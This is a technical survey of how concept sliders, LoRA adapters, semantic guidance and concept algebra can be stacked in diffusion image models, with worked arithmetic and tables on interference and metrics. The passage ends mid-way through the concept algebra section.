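# Composing multiple concept sliders and semantic directions in diffusion image models

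## Diffusion models, guidance and what counts as a direction

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. *WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls diffusion the dominant approach to generating images from written prompts.

Prompts give only coarse control over an image. It is hard to make a face look slightly older by rewording a prompt, and a small change of wording often produces an entirely different picture. Researchers have therefore built directions, which are reusable changes to a model's weights, noise prediction or internal representation that raise or lower one attribute of the output, such as age, smile or rust. A direction is multiplied by a number, called its strength, which lets a user apply it faintly, fully or in reverse. Directions that are active in the same generation form a stack.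 Much of the practical appeal of directions comes from stacking them. For example, an illustrator who wants an older, smiling figure in winter light needs to change three attributes at once and keep everything else the same.

### From noise to image

Training starts with real, captioned pictures. For each one, the training program picks a noise level t at random and mixes in that much static:

x_t = a_t · x_0 + σ_t · ε

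Here x_0 is the clean picture, ε is a grid of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and a_t and σ_t set how much of each goes into the noisy picture x_t. The network receives x_t, the noise level and the caption, and outputs an estimate of ε, called the noise prediction. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes, to shrink the squared difference between the noise prediction and ε.

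To generate an image, the program passes a grid of pure noise to the network together with the user's prompt. Subtracting the predicted noise and rescaling gives a guess at the clean picture, (x_t − σ_t × prediction) / a_t. Early on this guess is blurry, so the program moves only part of the way towards it, to a slightly lower noise level, and runs the network again. *Guidance Matters* (2026), a study of how researchers evaluate image models, uses 50 such steps for Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used open model, and 32 for the later Stable Diffusion 3.5. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes how the overall structure settles first and detail follows. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.

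The noise prediction is also, up to a known factor, a statement about probability. The score of a noisy image is the gradient of its log probability, meaning the change to all its values that makes the image more probable fastest. Lai and colleagues derive the relation

score = −(noise prediction) / σ_t

If σ_t is 0.5 and the network predicts noise of 0.8 at some point in the image, the score there is −1.6, and lowering the image's value at that point makes the image more probable. Removing predicted noise is the same operation as moving towards more probable images, which is why some papers describe directions in terms of noise and others in terms of scores. Many newer models predict a velocity or the clean image instead, but Lai and colleagues give formulas that convert each of these quantities into the others.

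The relation is exact only for a perfect network. Ho and Salimans (2022) point out in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that the design of a real network does not guarantee that its output is the gradient of any function. Arguments that treat combining directions as exact arithmetic on probabilities therefore hold only approximately in practice.

### Classifier-free guidance

A model that simply uses its prompt-conditioned prediction tends to follow the prompt loosely. Ho and Salimans's remedy, classifier-free guidance, is now standard. During training, the program blanks out the caption at random, typically one time in ten, so that a single network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without one. During generation it computes both predictions at every step and combines them:

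guided prediction = ε(no prompt) + s × [ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt)]

The number s is the guidance scale. At 0 the prompt has no effect, and at 1 the formula returns the ordinary prompted prediction. Above 1 the result goes past the prompted prediction. For example, if the unprompted prediction at some point is 0.2 and the prompted one is 0.3, a scale of 5.5 gives 0.75. (Ho and Salimans write the formula with a weight w, where s = 1 + w.) Larger scales make the image match the prompt more closely, but they also reduce variety between images and, in Ho and Salimans's samples, saturate the colours.

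The bracketed term in this formula, a difference between two noise predictions, is a kind of direction, and s is its strength. Many edits that act on the noise prediction have the same form. Guidance is usually already pushing the model strongly before a stack of edits is added, and it can spoil a picture on its own if its strength is set too high.

### Low-rank adapters

Much of a neural network consists of layers, and the core of a layer is a matrix, a table of weights that multiplies the layer's input. Retraining every matrix for each new attribute would be costly and would leave the user with a full-size copy of the model each time. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method for language models, which image researchers then took over. It freezes the original matrix W₀ and trains only a small correction:

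W = W₀ + αBA

The rank is the dimension that B and A share. If a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, W₀ holds 1,000,000 weights. At rank 4, B is 1,000 by 4 and A is 4 by 1,000, so together they have 8,000 trainable numbers, or 0.8% as many as W₀. The low rank also limits the correction, which responds to only four patterns in the layer's input and adds only four patterns to its output. Even so, Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two was enough to adapt a language model with layers 12,288 wide.

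In work on images, α is the strength. Zero gives back the original model, larger values increase the effect and negative values reverse it. A user can merge the correction into the weights, subtract it again later, or add a second one:

W = W₀ + α₁B₁A₁ + α₂B₂A₂

This addition is exact in the weights, but the corrections' effects on the image do not add exactly. The network applies nonlinear operations between its layers, and the result of each denoising step becomes the input to the next, so one correction can alter the visible effect of another.

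### Where a direction can act

A concept slider acts on the model's weights. *Concept Sliders* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a low-rank adapter that learns one attribute from opposing prompts or pairs of images.

Semantic guidance and concept algebra change the model's noise prediction during sampling and leave its weights unchanged. *SEGA* (2023), which introduced semantic guidance, illustrates it by subtracting "male" and adding "female" to turn a portrait of a king into one of a queen.

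A direction can also act on the model's internal representation, either the text embedding (the list of numbers that encodes the prompt) or the activations (the intermediate values the network computes before it predicts the noise). Steering vectors, the language-model counterpart of these methods, also act on activations. Researchers have disagreed about where directions work best. Kwon and colleagues, whose earlier method edits activations at the narrowest point of the network, argued that the noise prediction was unsuited to semantic edits, but the working examples in *SEGA* are evidence against that.

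The effect of a direction depends on when it is applied as well as where. Gandikota and colleagues keep their sliders off for the first steps so that the unmodified model can set the composition, and semantic guidance has a warm-up setting for the same purpose. Starting a direction later disturbs less of the picture but also limits how much the direction can change. Two experiments with the same stack can therefore produce different results if one switches it on earlier.

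### Four kinds of failure

A single direction is entangled when applying it alone changes something besides its target. For example, turning up "older" can also add glasses to a face. Gandikota and colleagues mention a more serious case from earlier prompt-based editing methods, in which changing a person's age could also change their race.

Interference takes at least two directions. For example, "older" and "smiling" may each work alone, but the smile half disappears when both are active. Detecting this requires images with each direction alone as well as images with both. Suppose that "older" lightens the hair by 2 units and "winter" lightens it by 3. If the pair lightens it by 5, both directions are entangled with hair colour but show no sign of interference. A change of 9 would mean that they interfere. A combined effect smaller than the sum needs more careful interpretation, since a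 face that already smiles as broadly as it can will not smile any more. Even directions that never interfere can limit how long a stack can grow, because their small entanglements add up.

Sometimes all the attributes appear but attach to the wrong objects. For example, a prompt for a red cup beside a blue plate can yield a blue cup beside a red plate. This can happen even when no direction is applied. When Liang and colleagues asked for five mariachi musicians, each with a different instrument, even GPT-Image-2 and Seedream-4.5, two of the strongest commercial models in their comparison, mixed up the instruments or left some out. Researchers studying stacked directions therefore need to measure how often the unmodified model makes such mistakes before attributing them to the directions.

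Loss of image quality is damage to the picture, regardless of what it shows. For example, a portrait may show an older, smiling person, as requested, but with six fingers on one hand.

### What the usual image metrics measure

CLIP is a network that converts images and texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for images and texts that match. The CLIP score, from *CLIPScore* (2021), is the rescaled cosine similarity between an image's list and a text's, and it measures how well the two match overall. It barely reflects which attribute belongs to which object. Liang and colleagues show that it stays high when two subjects have swapped colours.

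LPIPS, from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018), measures the distance between two images in the internal features of a recognition network, calibrated on human judgements of similarity. A low value means that an edit changed little, but LPIPS does not separate wanted changes from unwanted ones. *Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2024) lists layout, pose and semantic content among the differences that such metrics capture poorly.

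DINO similarity compares two images using summaries produced by DINO, a general-purpose vision network. Each summary is a single list of 768 numbers that, according to *DiffSim* (2024), emphasises an object's category more than its fine appearance. The similarity score will therefore clearly reflect a dog turning into a cat, but may not clearly reflect a change in the pattern of the dog's coat.

FID measures the distance between two collections of images, usually generated ones and real ones. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) contrasts it with metrics that compare individual images, and *Guidance Matters* adds that it cannot assess whether an image fits its prompt. FID also does not track the quality of individual images. In one of Ho and Salimans's experiments, with 50,000 images per setting, raising the guidance scale from 1.1 to 5 made individual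 images more faithful but worsened FID from 1.55 to 26.22 because the collection became less varied.

Learned preference scores come from networks trained on people's choices between images. *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward* (2026) uses three of them, PickScore, ImageReward and HPS, to estimate what human viewers like. These scores can rise while the image gets worse. For the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse", *Guidance Matters* reports that HPS rose from 31.45 to 32.60 as the guidance scale increased from 5.5 to 20, although the image had begun to degrade. PickScore did not show this bias over the same range. Liang and colleagues compared the scores with human judgements of 16 models' aesthetic quality and found rank correlations of 0.05 for ImageReward and 0.24 for HPS, where 1 is perfect agreement. This weakness matters for stacks because several strong directions may well oversaturate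 an image much as guidance does, and a preference score could then rise.

### How many, and by what standard

Unlike these metrics, selectivity tracks a named attribute. It is the change in the target attribute divided by the largest change in any other measured attribute, on a common scale, so a value below 1 means that another attribute changed more than the target. *Measured Sliders* (2026) compares several sliders for the direction of light across 553 prompts on Stable Diffusion XL. Two of them, Text Slider and the paper's own method, have the same DINO similarity, 0.957, but selectivity is 0.54 for Text Slider and 1.76 for the paper's method. The paper's method learns from image measurements, which presumably helps it on a test made of measurements.

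The number of directions combined is hard to interpret without their strengths, because fifty directions at a barely visible strength may be easier to combine than three at full strength. The same coefficient may not produce equal effects on two sliders, so *Measured Sliders* calibrates each one on finished images.

The best-known claims about stacking directions rely on different measures of success. Gandikota and colleagues report that more than 50 sliders compose without degrading output quality, while *SEGA* describes directions that apply together "without interference". An image can be high quality but lack half of the requested attributes, and directions can avoid interfering with one another even if each is entangled, meaning that it also changes attributes other than its target. How many directions can a user stack, at strengths that visibly change the image, before the attributes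 interfere with one another or the image degrades, and which measurements can reliably show this?

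## How low-rank concept sliders are trained and stacked

Many later sliders build on the 2023 method of Gandikota and colleagues, which appeared at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2024. The method trains each slider independently of the others, using a frozen image model and, in the simplest case, three short prompts. A user can then stack several sliders by adding them to the same model and choosing a strength for each.

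### From a target distribution to a training target

The method begins with a formula for the images that the finished slider should favour. Let c_t be the target concept ("person"), c₊ the attribute to strengthen ("old person") and c₋ its opposite ("young person"). The adapted model should produce an image X with probability

P*(X | c_t) ∝ P(X | c_t) × [P(c₊ | X) / P(c₋ | X)]^η

Here P is the original model's distribution, and the bracket compares how well "old" and "young" fit the image. The exponent η sets the size of the shift. If "old" fits an image three times as well as "young" and η is 2, the image's probability rises ninefold relative to that of an image both descriptions fit equally. The first factor keeps the results close to what the original model would generate for "person".

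A diffusion model does not output these probabilities, but Bayes' rule replaces P(c₊ | X) with P(X | c₊)P(c₊)/P(X). P(X) cancels in the ratio, and taking the gradient of the logarithm removes the remaining constants. This leaves a sum of scores, which translates directly into noise predictions:

target prediction = ε(c_t) + η × [ε(c₊) − ε(c₋)]

The frozen model can compute everything on the right-hand side, so training a slider this way requires no photographs. In each training step, the program partly denoises an image of a person, runs the frozen model on it with all three prompts and combines the predictions. It then adjusts the adapter to bring the adapted model's prediction for the prompt "person" closer to the combined prediction. For example, if the frozen model predicts noise of 0.30 for "person", 0.36 for "old person" and 0.26 for "young person" at some point in the image, and η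 is 4, the target there is 0.70.

The bracket is a difference between two noise predictions, as in classifier-free guidance. Training stores its effect in the weights, so generating an image takes no extra predictions for "old" and "young", however many sliders are active. Retraining with a larger η strengthens the effect, but Gandikota and colleagues found that raising the finished adapter's strength α has the same effect. Their sliders worked about equally well at positive and negative strengths for attributes with a clear opposite, such as expensive and cheap, but had a restricted negative range for attributes that are hard to negate, such as glasses.

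### Preservation prompts

A single pair of prompts also picks up whatever the model associates with them. The instructions for the official code, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Concept Sliders for Precise Control of Diffusion Models*, warn that a plain age slider makes all old people male. The remedy is to write the attribute that should stay fixed into both prompts, and to do so for each of its values p:

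target prediction = ε(c_t) + η × Σ_p [ε(c₊, p) − ε(c₋, p)]

One term in the sum now compares "old woman" with "young woman" and another compares "old man" with "young man". Gender is the same within each comparison, so most of the association between age and gender cancels. Gandikota and colleagues treat race the same way.

A test of the age slider on 2,500 images compared the full method with versions that left out one or the other of its two main components. The test measured how often the person's race or gender changed, the strength of the edit (the change in CLIP score), and the overall change to the picture (LPIPS).

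| Age slider | Race or gender changed | Change in CLIP score | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 10% | 3.93 | 0.06 |
| Without preservation prompts | 36% | 3.39 | 0.17 |
| Without the low-rank constraint | 19% | 3.18 | 0.23 |

The full method also produced the largest change in CLIP score, so its lower rate did not come from weaker editing. The preservation prompts mattered more for race and gender, while the low-rank constraint mattered more for the rest of the picture.

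The paper calls the first measure "interference", but only one slider was active, so it measures that slider's entanglement rather than interference within a stack. A 10% rate still matters for stacks, because if ten sliders each independently changed race or gender in 10% of images, about 65% of images would contain at least one such change, even without interference. Most sliders are probably less entangled with race and gender than an age slider is, so this figure is only an illustration.

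Preservation prompts protect only the attributes they list. Gandikota and colleagues call this a limitation and would prefer an automatic way to choose those attributes. The problem is worse when sliders are stacked, because the person who trains an age slider cannot know which other sliders a user will later combine with it.

### Learning from pairs of images

Some attributes, such as the exact shape of an eyebrow, are hard to put into words. For these, the method learns from pairs of images that differ only in the attribute, for example the same face with small eyes (A) and large eyes (B). The program adds noise ε to both and minimises

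‖ε₋(x_t^A) − ε‖² + ‖ε₊(x_t^B) − ε‖²

where ε₋ is the model's prediction with the adapter at negative strength and ε₊ its prediction with the adapter at positive strength. Reversing the sign of the adapter must therefore turn a model that is good at denoising A into one that is good at denoising B. Features that A and B share give the adapter no reason to change the prediction, so it learns mainly the difference. A handful of pairs is enough: Gandikota and colleagues mention artists who use six to eight.

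Gandikota and colleagues' eye-size slider enlarged the eyes in generated faces to 2.75 times their original area, with an LPIPS score of 0.06. Two methods that learn a concept from unpaired images, Custom Diffusion and Textual Inversion, enlarged the eyes less and changed the pictures more, with LPIPS scores of 0.23 and 0.21. The team also made image pairs by varying single units inside StyleGAN, an older face generator, and trained sliders on those pairs to control features such as the distance between the eyes.

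Training in both directions does not guarantee that an edit is reversible. In *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext*, Golenderov, Mazyar and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter to turn on the lamps in photographs of rooms. They used a second adapter to turn lamps off, because a bright lamp can wash out details that the model then has to reconstruct.

### Switching the slider on late

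Gandikota and colleagues keep a slider off for the first steps, an idea they took from an earlier editing technique called SDEdit. Noise levels conventionally count down from 1,000 (pure noise) to 0. The researchers held the slider's strength fixed, varied its starting point over 2,500 images and found that starting between 750 and 850, after the first 15–25% of the range, gave the best compromise. The delay lets users raise the strength further before the image loses its structure.

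Gandikota and Bau (2025), in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, measured how long an image's composition takes to settle. At each step, they calculated the finished image implied by the current noise prediction and compared it with the model's final image. The composition took about 30% of the steps to settle in the ordinary version of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), but only the first step in distilled versions, which developers have retrained to need only a few steps. On a four-step distilled model, a slider turned on only after the composition settles can therefore act on only three of the steps.

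### Adding sliders together

A stack of n sliders changes each adapted weight matrix to

W = W₀ + α₁B₁A₁ + α₂B₂A₂ + … + αₙBₙAₙ

The rank of a sum of matrices is at most the sum of their ranks, so a stack of n sliders, each of rank r, has rank at most nr, and never more than the smaller dimension of W₀. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, fifty sliders of rank 4 can together reach rank 200, and 250 can reach full rank. The low-rank constraint that helped the single age slider is therefore much looser for a large stack, and the ablation does not show that it still helps there.

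The weight updates add exactly and commute, so the order of adding them makes no difference apart from tiny rounding errors. Published figures often show sliders being added to a stack one at a time, but the final image would be the same in any order. *UniSlider* (2026), a different kind of slider, applies the second edit to the output of the first, so swapping them can change the result.

Within one layer and for one fixed input, the effects of stacked adapters add exactly too. This stops being true once a second layer is involved. Take two layers so simple that each multiplies its input by a single number, w₁ and then w₂. One slider adds α₁d₁ to the first number and another adds α₂d₂ to the second. For an input x, the output is

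(w₂ + α₂d₂)(w₁ + α₁d₁)x = w₂w₁x + α₁w₂d₁x + α₂d₂w₁x + α₁α₂d₁d₂x

The two middle terms are the effects of each slider alone, and the last term appears only when both are active. If w₁, w₂ and x are all 1 and each slider adds 0.1, the separate effects sum to 0.20 but the joint effect is 0.21. Doubling both strengths raises these to 0.40 and 0.44. The separate effects double, but the interaction quadruples from 0.01 to 0.04, which is one reason to expect strong stacks to fail sooner than weak ones. The number of pairs that can interact also grows, from one for two sliders to 1,225 for fifty. Real sliders each alter many layers at once, so stacking them produces many more such terms.

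The algebra does not determine whether these interactions are large enough to notice. *Measured Sliders* reports that the combined effect of its sliders differed from the sum of their individual effects by 0.065 for pairs and 0.116 for triples, on a scale where 1 is an attribute's normal range of variation. Some differences are desirable. A smile should crease an old face more deeply than a young one, so a model that draws both attributes well will produce wrinkles that neither slider produces alone.

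### Sliders that act on the text

Two later methods put the slider in the text encoder, the network that converts a prompt into embeddings, and leave the image network alone.

*Prompt Sliders for Fine-Grained Control, Editing and Erasing of Concepts* (Sridhar and Vasconcelos, 2024) keeps the training target of Concept Sliders, including the preservation prompts, but replaces the adapter with an artificial word. Training adjusts the word's 768 numbers until adding the word to the prompt shifts the noise prediction as the target requires. Multiplying these numbers by α sets the strength. Each word takes up about 3 KB, compared with 8,922 KB for a low-rank adapter, and works on any model with the same text encoder.

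Users stack these sliders by appending several words to the prompt. The sliders can then affect one another in the text encoder, which processes all the words together and is sensitive to their order. The embedding for "smiling" may therefore depend on whether "age" comes before it. SDXL also limits prompts to 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), and fifty artificial words would use 50 of them. Gandikota and colleagues describe avoiding this limit as an advantage of adding sliders to the weights.

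Sridhar and Vasconcelos argue that low-rank adapters are hard to merge without losing independent control of each concept. This is fair for fusing several adapters into one, but the sum above keeps a separate strength for each slider. Their own method does not guarantee independence either. At high strength, their curly-hair slider noticeably changed the person's pose, while their age slider made only small changes to the background.

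*Text Slider* (Chiu, Fang and Chen, 2025) trains rank-4 adapters inside the text encoder. The training target has the same form as before but uses embeddings instead of noise predictions. It is the embedding of "person" plus the differences between the embeddings of the positive and negative prompts. Training doesn't involve the image network and takes about 9 minutes for an SDXL slider, compared with 54 minutes for a Concept Slider on the same hardware. The stacked-weights formula now applies to the encoder's matrices. Sliders can interact first in the encoder, and again when the image network turns the combined embedding into a picture.

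Chiu and colleagues also tested a version without training, which adds the difference between two prompt embeddings. Several such differences would sum exactly in embedding space, but each had a weaker effect than a trained slider at the same setting.

Their comparison of ranks suggests that lower-rank adapters tolerate a wider range of strengths. The usable range for age ran from 0 to 0.4 at rank 4, but only to 0.2 at rank 8 and 0.1 at rank 16. Above these limits, the edit's effect dropped abruptly. The range may narrow partly because a higher-rank adapter makes a larger change per unit of strength. Even at rank 4, excessive strengths produced unnatural expressions and distorted shapes.

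Both text-based methods transfer between models, and so do ordinary Concept Sliders when the models are closely related, but the relative strengths of the sliders in a stack may change. Gandikota and Bau trained sliders on SDXL and applied them to its distilled versions, measuring each effect as a percentage change in CLIP score. The age and smile sliders had almost equal effects on SDXL (20.4% and 19.7%), but not on SDXL-Turbo (19.0% and 33.5%) or SDXL-Lightning (24.8% and 14.0%). In Chiu and colleagues' tests, a curly-hair slider's effect fell from 1.29 points of CLIP score on SDXL to 0.16 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, while a smile slider's effect rose from 3.83 to 5.23. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has only one of SDXL's two text encoders, so it received only part of each slider. CLIP score is a rough measure of strength, but differences this large suggest that users should readjust a stack after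 moving it to another model.

### Directions discovered from one prompt

All of these methods require someone to name or illustrate each attribute. Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, instead look for the main ways in which a model's images of one subject already vary. They generate about 5,000 images from a single prompt, such as "picture of a monster", and convert them into CLIP features. Principal component analysis then finds the direction in which these features vary most, the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The program trains one low-rank adapter for each direction v_i by minimising

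1 − cos(Δφ_i, v_i)

where Δφ_i is the change in CLIP features that the adapter causes. The loss reaches 0 when the change points exactly along v_i. Finding 64 directions takes under two hours on one graphics processor. A person or a language model then looks at what each slider does and gives it a name.

The sliders' target directions are at right angles, so two stacked sliders should not duplicate each other. They may still interfere, because the loss measures each slider's effect separately, and adapters with perpendicular effects on CLIP features can change the same weights. In their main tests of variety, Gandikota, Wu and colleagues stacked only three sliders per image, chosen at random from 32.

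Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*, use larger sets of sliders to study what multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, expect a "trustworthy" face or an "expensive" artwork to look like. For each of four subject areas, they trained 64 rank-1 sliders and picked ten with recognisable effects. In each trial, they change one slider, leave the other nine unchanged, and have the language model choose between the old and new images. They point out that the sliders in any subset remain at right angles to one another. This is true of the target directions, but it does not establish that a slider has the same visible effect at every setting of the other nine.

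### Models and sliders in use in 2026

Gandikota and colleagues worked with SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.4, both now old. SDXL remains a common test model because so many sliders exist for it, and *Measured Sliders* uses it alongside FLUX.1-dev. Cherep and colleagues use the faster FLUX.1-schnell. The FLUX models, from Black Forest Labs, use a transformer, while SDXL uses a U-Net, an older type of network.

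The original training target does not always work well on newer models. The official instructions for Concept Sliders describe FLUX training as experimental and warn that results may be worse than on SDXL. *Measured Sliders* compared two light-direction sliders on FLUX.1-dev that were identical except that one learned from a difference between text prompts and the other from measurements of the image. As slider strength increased, the light shifted consistently in the requested direction in 9.6% of tests with the text-trained slider and 99.8% with the measurement-trained one. Light direction may be unusually hard to convey through prompts, so the gap could be smaller for attributes such as age or smile.

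Much of the newer work adds sliders to models that edit existing pictures from instructions. *SliderEdit* (2026) trains rank-16 adapters on one of these models, FLUX.1 Kontext, and gives each part of a compound instruction its own strength. Other recent sliders need no training, including FreeSliders and *FlowSlider* (Endo, Hao and Sumi, 2026). *FlowSlider* runs on FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. It splits each update to the picture into a part that preserves the original and a part that moves the picture towards the new prompt, and the slider scales only the second part.

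## How semantic guidance and concept algebra combine edits

A user can combine sliders only for attributes that already have a trained slider. Semantic guidance and concept algebra don't need trained sliders because they compute each edit from written prompts while the model generates the image. For each attribute, semantic guidance adds a small term to the noise prediction, while concept algebra replaces the part of the prediction that represents the attribute.

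### Adding noise predictions

The simplest way to combine several prompts is to add up their effects on the noise prediction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, derived this rule, usually known as Composable Diffusion, from the probability of an image x that shows n concepts:

P(x | c₁, …, cₙ) ∝ P(x) × P(c₁ | x) × … × P(cₙ | x)

This formula assumes that the concepts are independent of one another given the image. Bayes' rule and the gradient of the logarithm then turn the product into a sum, as they did for concept sliders:

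combined prediction = ε(no prompt) + Σ w_i × [ε(c_i) − ε(no prompt)]

With one concept, this is classifier-free guidance, and the weight w_i is the guidance scale. To exclude a concept, Liu and colleagues use ε(no prompt) + w × [ε(wanted) − ε(unwanted)]. They always include a wanted concept, because "not dark" alone could mean a bright picture or random noise.

The rule favours images that fit each description as a whole. Combining "a dog" with "the sky" produced a dog-shaped cloud, while the single prompt "a dog and the sky" produced a dog under the sky. The rule can also count shared content twice. In one of the paper's examples, the combined prompts "a church" and "a forest behind the church" both push the image towards a church.

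Liu and colleagues tested the rule on models that had learned from one label at a time. One model generated faces from a label for smiling, glasses or gender, and another generated simple objects at given positions. Classifiers checked 5,000 images per setting for all the requested concepts. The "expected" columns below show the success rate for one concept multiplied by itself, which is roughly the combined success rate if each concept failed independently.

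| Concepts requested | Faces: all correct | Faces: expected | Objects: all correct | Objects: expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | – | 86.4% | – |
| 2 | 92.7% | 98.5% | 59.2% | 74.7% |
| 3 | 68.9% | 97.8% | 31.4% | 64.5% |

Success fell much faster than it would have if each concept failed independently. Addition may not be the only cause, since some combinations may have been rare in the training images. FID improved as concepts were added, from 18.7 to 17.0 for faces and from 29.3 to 10.5 for objects, so measuring image quality alone would not have revealed the problem.

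### Semantic guidance

Semantic guidance also adds differences between noise predictions, but it discards most of each difference first. At every denoising step, the program computes the noise prediction without a prompt, with the user's main prompt, and with a short prompt for each attribute, such as "glasses". For attribute i, it calculates

ψ_i = ε(attribute i) − ε(no prompt)

and reverses the sign if the user wants to remove the attribute.

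The program then keeps the numbers in ψ_i whose absolute values are above a chosen percentile and sets the rest to zero. *SEGA* reports that keeping 1–5% of the numbers is enough for most edits, while style changes need about 10%. Stable Diffusion 1.5 works on a compressed image with 64 × 64 positions and four numbers at each, or 16,384 in total, so keeping 5% leaves about 820.

The program multiplies the remaining entries by the attribute's strength, s_i. Strengths of 3 or 4 are enough for delicate changes, and *SEGA* reports that values above 20 often cause no visible damage. The result is γ_i, the guidance term for that attribute. The full formula is

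guided prediction = ε(no prompt) + s_g × [ε(main prompt) − ε(no prompt)] + Σ g_i γ_i

where s_g is the ordinary guidance scale and g_i is the weight of each attribute. For example, suppose that at one entry the model predicts noise of 0.20 without a prompt, 0.30 for the main prompt, 0.26 for "glasses" and 0.21 for "smile". With s_g at 7.5, ordinary guidance gives 0.95. If the glasses difference of 0.06 is large enough to survive its mask, a strength of 5 adds 0.30, for a total of 1.25. The smile difference of 0.01 probably falls below its threshold and adds nothing here, although it may be large elsewhere in the image.

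Each attribute has its own warm-up, a number of initial steps during which g_i is zero. A warm-up of 15 or more steps mostly limits an edit to details, while a large change in composition needs a shorter warm-up, perhaps five steps.

An optional setting, momentum, strengthens pushes that continue in the same direction from step to step. The program keeps a running average ν_i of an attribute's past terms and adds a fraction s_m of it to the current one:

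γ_i = s_i × (masked ψ_i) + s_m × ν_i

next ν_i = β × ν_i + (1 − β) × γ_i

If the masked difference stays constant and s_m is 0.5, γ_i gradually rises to twice its original size. The momentum average builds up during the warm-up, so an edit that starts late can still make a substantial change. Momentum also makes edits less sparse, because the average from earlier steps still changes entries that have left the mask.

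Without masks, warm-up or momentum, this formula is the same as Composable Diffusion with the main prompt as one more concept. The masks are therefore the main reason to expect semantic guidance to combine multiple edits better than Composable Diffusion does.

The numerical terms are less reusable than the prompts that produce them. In one demonstration, *SEGA* computed a "glasses" term on one image and added it to six others generated from the same starting noise, but glasses appeared in only three of them. Computing a new term for each image solved the problem.

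### How much sparse edits overlap

*SEGA* argues that concepts are "largely isolated" because each uses only a small fraction of the noise prediction, so several can be applied without interfering. This argument weakens as more concepts are added. Suppose each concept's mask covers 5% of the entries, chosen at random. With 20 concepts, the chance that an entry in one mask is in none of the other 19 is 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%, so about 62% of each concept's entries are shared with at least one other concept. With 1% masks, about 17% are shared.

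| Concepts in the stack | Shared entries, 1% masks | Shared entries, 5% masks | Shared entries, 10% masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 4 | 3% | 14% | 27% |
| 10 | 9% | 37% | 61% |
| 20 | 17% | 62% | 86% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | 99% |

The user study in *SEGA* combined four attributes at a time. Four random 5% masks would overlap little, so good results with four attributes are weak evidence that twenty would also combine well.

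Masks for facial attributes should overlap more than random masks. A visualisation in *SEGA* shows that the mask for "glasses" closely follows where the glasses appear. Smiles, beards and lipstick all change the area around the mouth, so their masks probably share many entries.

The differences are also larger in some parts of an image than in others, whatever the attribute. In *LEDITS++*, a follow-up to semantic guidance, Brack, Friedrich and colleagues (2023) observe that the differences generally highlight outlines and the edges of objects. In *Deconstructing Guidance*, Jeong, Sohn and colleagues (2026) found large differences on objects and small ones on backgrounds. They explain that the model's predictions are more certain for noisy patches of objects, so changing the prompt shifts them more. A mask that keeps the largest values will therefore tend to select the face in a portrait,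 even for attributes that have little else in common.

Suppose the face and hair fill a quarter of the picture and every 5% mask falls at random within that quarter. Each mask then covers 20% of the quarter's entries. In a stack of four concepts, each concept would share about 49% of its entries with at least one other, compared with 14% if the masks were spread over the whole picture. In a stack of 20, it would share about 99%. A hat and a beard would overlap less than random placement implies, and a smile and a beard probably more.

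Overlap does not always cause interference. Where two masks share an entry, their terms add, so they may reinforce each other or cancel out. Edits with separate masks can also interfere, because the network processes the whole image at the next step and the program then recalculates every mask. The overlap figures therefore show how far sparsity alone can keep edits apart, but they do not predict how often a stack of edits will fail.

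Brack and colleagues try to keep edits separate with a second mask, built from cross-attention, the part of the network that links words in a prompt to places in the image. The program averages the attention maps for an edit's prompt on a coarse 16 × 16 grid, enlarges the result and keeps the areas with the highest values. An entry changes only if it is in both this mask and the original one. In a test on photographs with labelled objects, the combined mask matched the objects' outlines better than either mask alone.

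*LEDITS++* also reports a test on 100 photographs of faces, making three edits at once from a set of five attributes. Ten combinations and ten random seeds gave 10,000 images for each setting of each method. *LEDITS++* balanced matching the requested attributes (CLIP score) with preserving the original photograph (LPIPS) better than its competitors did. The comparison did not include the same edits made one at a time, so it does not measure interference between edits. The second mask should help most when the edits belong in different places, such as a hat and a beard. It is less likely to separate a smile from a beard, since both prompts direct attention to the mouth.

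### Concept algebra

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, treat a concept as a variable, such as sex or artistic style, that can take several values. They prove that if the concepts satisfy a condition called causal separability, each has its own subspace of the score, a set of directions along which only that concept moves the score. Concept algebra finds this subspace and replaces only the part of the score that lies in it. In practice it uses noise predictions, which are equivalent to the score up to a known factor.

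The user first writes a set of spanning prompts, x₀ to x_k, that differ in the target concept but are otherwise as similar as possible. For the concept of sex, Wang and colleagues use "a man" and "a woman". For style, they use 28 prompts of the form "a portrait of a mathematician in Art Deco style", with styles from a list by ChatGPT.

At each denoising step, the program computes the noise prediction for every spanning prompt and subtracts the prediction for x₀ from each of the others. Content that the prompts share, such as the mathematician, should largely cancel. The differences that remain span the estimated subspace:

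estimated subspace = span{ε(x₁) − ε(x₀), …, ε(x_k) − ε(x₀)}

With many prompts, the program keeps only the main directions among these differences, enough to account for a chosen share of their variation.

The last step is the replacement. Let P be the projection onto the subspace, which extracts the part of any vector that lies in it. Then

edited prediction = (I − P) ε(original prompt) + P ε(new prompt)

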